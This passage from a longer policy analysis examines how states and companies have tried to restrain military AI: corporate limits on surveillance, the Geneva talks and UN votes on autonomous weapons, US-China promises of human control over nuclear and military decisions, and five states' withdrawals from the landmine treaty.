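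If Unit 8200's calls did go to Amazon under these terms, Microsoft's refusal may have moved them to a supplier with less power to object. It is not known whether the Nimbus contract would cover the calls.

### Why Microsoft escaped the penalty that Anthropic met

The Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its contracts for refusing to allow two uses of Claude. Nine months after its own decision, Microsoft still listed Israel's defence ministry as a customer.

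One reason is that Microsoft asked for much less. It withdrew particular services from one unit and left the rest of the ministry's systems running. Unit 8200 could also take its data elsewhere, while the Pentagon had no ready alternative to Claude. Israel therefore had little to gain from a public fight with a company it still needed for other work.

European law gave Microsoft a self-interested reason to act. IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026) reports that the Israeli subsidiary's work had exposed the company to possible prosecution in Europe. The army collected the calls in Gaza and the West Bank, but Microsoft was storing them on servers in the European Union. Microsoft may have seen more risk in continuing than in stopping, whereas Anthropic would have avoided its legal trouble by giving in.

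The most important difference is probably which government each company offended. Israel could have cancelled its contracts with Microsoft, but it has no authority over Microsoft's US business. The US government could also act against Anthropic's civilian business, until a court intervened.

Smith wrote that Microsoft applies its ban on mass surveillance "in every country around the world". The ban would be hardest to enforce against the US government. Microsoft is one of the eight suppliers for the Pentagon's classified networks, and without the text of its contract, it is unclear whether the company could cut off an American intelligence unit as it did an Israeli one.

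## Agreements between states on autonomous weapons and nuclear command

An agreement between states could restrain rivals at the same time, unlike Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance, which binds only its customers, or the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which binds only American forces. Such agreements are the usual remedy for a prisoner's dilemma like the one in the two-state game. States' efforts on military AI range from an understanding between two presidents to talks on a possible treaty, but nothing they have agreed so far legally stops anyone from building an autonomous weapon. The best available test of a binding ban is the 1997 treaty on landmines, which five states near Russia left between December 2025 and February 2026.

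### The veto in the Geneva talks

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its members write a separate protocol for each kind of weapon. Existing protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

The convention's 128 member states take decisions by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. There is a reasonable case for this rule, because a treaty on autonomous weapons would achieve little if the states building them stayed out. But the rule also gives those states the most power over the text, since they can refuse anything that would deny them a weapon they want.

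A group of government experts, chaired by the Netherlands, worked on the elements of a possible agreement without deciding whether it would be legally binding. Their 2025 draft would have prohibited any autonomous weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. It would have required "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over all others, for example by limiting the kinds of target and how long and how far the weapon may search.

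The prohibition would change little, because a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war is already illegal. The limits on targets, time and area would matter more. They would allow the drone that hunts for one model of tank, but an officer might have to confine it to a particular valley for half an hour. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to go further and ban all autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably. Its proposal would still allow the tank-hunting drone, under restrictions, if it was predictable. A ban using China's five-part definition would cover almost none of the weapons that armies want.

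By September 2025, 42 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), an international coalition of campaign groups. A year later the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced that all 128 countries had agreed on a text. Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* reports that the coalition's director, Nicole van Rooijen, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text.

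### What the review conference decided

The convention's members began meeting on 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. More than 100 states wanted a new treaty. Shpodareva, citing The Guardian, reports that Russia dragged out the talks to prevent tighter limits and that the United States did not support binding rules either. Although Ukraine is testing autonomous weapons in a war, it was among the states that supported or were open to a protocol.

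The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 but did not commit to making it binding. The expert group will also recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). It is some progress, because the members had previously agreed only to discuss what an instrument might contain. But Russia and the United States gave up very little by agreeing, since each can block the final text in 2028 or insist that it be voluntary, and can keep building autonomous weapons until then.

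States that want a treaty could negotiate outside the convention, in a forum without a veto. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) makes the case for such a forum. Supporters of a landmine ban did the same in the 1990s, after the convention failed to produce one. They got a strong treaty within about a year, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel never joined it. The same states would probably stay out of an autonomous weapons treaty made this way. The treaty might still influence them by making the weapons disreputable, or by discouraging companies and allies from helping to build such weapons.

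### The votes in the General Assembly

No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, and the votes there show that few governments openly oppose new rules. The Assembly's disarmament committee, which includes every member state, votes on a draft resolution in the autumn, and the full Assembly normally votes in December. These resolutions are not legally binding.

| Year | Committee vote (for, against, abstaining) | Full Assembly vote | Against in the full Assembly |
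|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 | 163 in favour | | |

The 2024 figures come from Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*, and the UN's summary, *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*, names the three opponents. The UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents and abstainers of December 2025. The 2026 figure is the Red Cross's count of states that supported the committee's resolution in October.

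The clearest change from 2024 was that the United States and Israel voted against the 2025 resolution. In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the UN Security Council that his government rejected attempts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. The resolution asked the convention's members to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiations" and did not attempt central governance, so the American vote looks more like opposition to the direction of the talks than to anything in the text.

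Russia's position has been the most consistent. Its delegate told the committee of the UN General Assembly in 2023 that Russia would vote against the first resolution on autonomous weapons, and it also voted against the next two. China abstained on the third, in 2025, which fits its practice of supporting talks in principle while defining such weapons narrowly. India opposed the first resolution but not the second. It neither opposed the third nor abstained, so it must have voted in favour or been absent.

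Poland was the only EU member to abstain on the resolution in 2025, and none voted against it. Britain and Ukraine also neither opposed it nor abstained. Voting in favour requires no immediate sacrifice from most European governments, because the resolution does not restrict their own programmes. The votes are therefore weak evidence of what these governments would give up under a treaty.

The Red Cross described the 2026 resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument, which is firmer than the 2025 wording. Votes for it in committee still rose, from 156 to 163. But a month later the same states could not get a mandate to negotiate in Geneva, where a single opponent could block it.

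### Declarations that bind nobody

Some governments have tried voluntary principles instead, hoping that states would sign more readily if they risked less. In 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The United States announced its own political declaration at the first summit.

| Text | States endorsing | United States | China |
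|---|---|---|---|
| Call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| US political declaration, revised November 2023 | 58 by late 2024 | Yes | No |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 states attending | No | No |

Russia endorsed none of the four. About as many states signed in Seoul as in The Hague, although China, which had signed in The Hague, did not. Far fewer signed in A Coruña, among them Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine.

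The US declaration consists mostly of reliability rules much like the Pentagon's own. A state that already tests its weapons gives up nothing by endorsing them. Governments that endorse the declaration agree to review whether new weapons are lawful, test AI for well-defined uses, have senior officials oversee the most dangerous applications, keep a way to switch systems off, and train staff not to trust a machine's output too readily.

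Even so, endorsing the declaration guarantees little. Israel endorsed it, but if the reports are right, its officers rushed their checks of Lavender's targets, showing the excessive trust in software that the declaration is meant to prevent. Other states have no procedure for challenging Israel about this.

The United States refused to endorse the A Coruña text in 2026, although it had endorsed earlier ones and such texts suit a military that wants its weapons to work. Its refusal shows that a state may reject a text even when endorsing it would hinder its military very little. The text came less than a month after Hegseth told his officials to treat slowness as the greater danger, and signing a list of 20 principles would have conflicted with that message. The Dutch defence minister instead blamed the prisoner's dilemma between rivals.

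### What Biden and Xi agreed about nuclear weapons

The most important promise about military AI came in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words of the White House. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that an official Chinese summary echoed the point. It was a political statement, so neither country would break any law by ignoring it.

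The promise made in Lima covers only the decision itself and doesn't limit AI in early warning, in planning or in the advice a leader receives. Suppose software classifies satellite data as showing incoming missiles and recommends a launch, and a president with a few minutes and no other source of information gives the order. A human would still have made the decision, but would have relied almost entirely on the software to make it.

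Neither side can readily check that the other is keeping a promise to maintain human control of nuclear weapons. Satellites can count missile silos, but to verify human control, inspectors would have to read the software in a state's most secret systems and watch officers follow their launch procedures. Any government that allowed this would show its rival how to disrupt its nuclear forces. It could also change the software as soon as the inspectors left.

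The promise may hold anyway, because neither leader has much to gain from breaking it. A faulty warning system that could launch by itself might destroy the country it was built to protect, and few leaders want to give up their most important decision. In the two-state game, this is the range where a state takes care whatever its rival does. The main exception is a government that fears a sudden attack will kill its leaders before they can respond. The Soviet Union prepared for that case by building Perimeter, a system that could pass on a launch order if the leadership was dead, though officers in a bunker were still meant to take part. AI could make such a system more tempting to a state whose nuclear forces are small or vulnerable.

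The nuclear powers have been less willing to accept a broader version of the promise. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to adopt a demand that human control and oversight be maintained over nuclear "command, control and communications systems" (quoted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). Six of the nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea) voted against it, but China did not.

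These votes do not prove that the six want machines to launch missiles. The United States, Britain and France had jointly promised human control in 2022, and the resolution would also have covered communications and warning systems that they may want to automate further. But a government that votes against human oversight at the United Nations is in an awkward position when it asks others to trust its promise of human control.

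Washington has also weakened the promise at home by rescinding Biden's guidance on nuclear launch decisions. But the ban in the Senate's defence bill would make the American commitment much harder to drop.

### The Shenzhen meeting and the new AI dialogue

Trump and Xi may have gone further than the Lima statement when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails".

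The Chinese account is much vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Xinhua, the state news agency, quoted Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against security risks and keep AI under human control. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the state-run newspaper Global Times, places the remark between trade and Taiwan and does not connect it to weapons. Xi's words are compatible with what Bessent described, but they could equally refer to civilian AI such as chatbots.

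If Bessent is right, the two leaders have in effect reaffirmed the nuclear promise, since using a nuclear weapon is a major military action. But neither account mentions nuclear weapons in this connection. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) reports that Xi repeated at a meeting with Trump and Vladimir Putin later that day that a nuclear war must never be fought, but he did not mention AI.

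The word "major" also leaves room for most of the autonomous weapons that armies are building. A drone strike on a single truck is not a major military action, even if the drone finds and destroys the truck by itself, and perhaps neither is a swarm attack that destroys 50. An officer's approval of a whole operation in the morning might count as human involvement in every attack that follows. Hegseth could probably continue with his planned Autonomous Warfare Command without breaking the understanding.

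Bessent told CNBC that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and said the United States must stay ahead in that competition. He may be right about decisions to start a war, because both sides benefit from keeping people in charge of them. Agreements about battlefield decisions are harder to separate from competition, because the main reason to remove people from those decisions is to react faster than the enemy.

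American and Chinese officials also held talks on AI before Xi's visit to Washington in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, hold another dialogue on AI by November, and sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Trump also told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

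Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. Neither arrangement exists yet. He thinks one likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent from one country breaking into computers in the other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said that an incident affecting nuclear command should be reported quickly to both leaders (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*).

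A channel for governments to explain software failures to each other doesn't restrain anyone, but it could stop an accident from looking like an attack. It doesn't depend on trust the way a ban does, because a government whose software has gone wrong has its own reasons to explain before the other side retaliates. Secrecy is the main obstacle, since a full explanation may reveal what the software was for.

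On 11 November Bessent announced that the dialogue had been established. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. This would be useful because it could give each side more confidence that the other tests its systems. The two sides do not appear to have held a formal round by early December. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, and China's government objected.

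### The landmine treaty under threat

No treaty on military AI has yet been tested by a serious threat, but the treaty on anti-personnel landmines has. It is legally binding and had 166 members in mid-2025. Members may not use, make, stockpile or transfer these mines, however useful they might be.

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025 that they were leaving the Ottawa treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines. Finland followed on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. The defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states had said in March that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their forces needed more freedom in choosing weapons. Russia, their likely enemy, never joined the treaty and has laid mines across much of Ukraine.

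A withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, and the departing state must explain its reasons to the other members and the UN Security Council. If that state is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over. Finland's withdrawal took effect on 10 January 2026. If Russia had attacked in November 2025 and the war had continued past that date, Finland would have had to fight the whole war without these mines.

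The wartime rule is meant to stop states from abandoning the ban just when it matters. But it also gives governments that fear they may need the weapon later a reason to leave while they are still at peace, as all five states did.

Ukraine could not leave in this way because it was already at war. In July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the treaty's operation instead, although the treaty does not allow for suspension. Several members objected, but they had no way to make Ukraine comply, and few would have wanted to punish a country under invasion.

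About 160 states, roughly 97 per cent of the members, remain in the landmine ban. That figure overstates how well the ban holds under threat, because most of those states face no enemy against whom landmines would help much. Five of the six NATO members with a land border with Russia left. Norway stayed, and its government argued that weakening the ban would make it easier for warring parties elsewhere to use mines again. Norway's border with Russia is short and lies in the Arctic, so it probably gave up less by staying than Finland would have, but its choice shows that having a threatening neighbour does not by itself determine whether a state leaves.

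Before 2025, the treaty's members had also destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, and the five that left now have to buy or make new ones. In December 2025, after all five had given notice, the General Assembly still backed the treaty by 159 votes to 1, with Russia opposed and 19 states abstaining. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* nevertheless described withdrawals from humanitarian disarmament treaties as one of the main worries of that year's session.

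### What helps a promise between states to last

Whether these agreements have held seems to depend more on how much military advantage states give up than on legal force. The landmine treaty is binding and has detailed exit rules, but it lost the members that most wanted the weapon. The nuclear statement is a single unenforceable sentence, and neither side is known to have broken it, though a breach could easily remain secret. The Geneva convention's ban on blinding lasers has also held since 1995, partly because armies have other ways to disable an enemy.

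Verification catches states that cheat while claiming to comply, but the five states that gave up the landmine ban did so openly. Better inspections would not have kept them in the treaty, except perhaps by proving that Russia had no mines, and Russia was never subject to inspection.

The landmine treaty's exit rules delayed withdrawal by six months and required a public explanation. The delay has some value because an army without a stockpile needs time to rebuild one, and its neighbours can see it doing so. The same rule would be much less useful in a ban on autonomous weapons, because new software may be enough to make an existing drone autonomous. A state could prepare the software during the notice period, or long before, and install it on the day it left the treaty.

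A ban on autonomous weapons would therefore have few of the advantages that have helped other promises last. The weapons are useful, the difference between a permitted drone and a forbidden one may be impossible to see from outside, and the states building most of them would have to consent. Limits on where and for how long a weapon may search have a better chance, because commanders also want to know where their drones are. Even these limits may become harder to agree on before 2028, since every army that comes to rely on autonomous weapons in the meantime will have more to give up.
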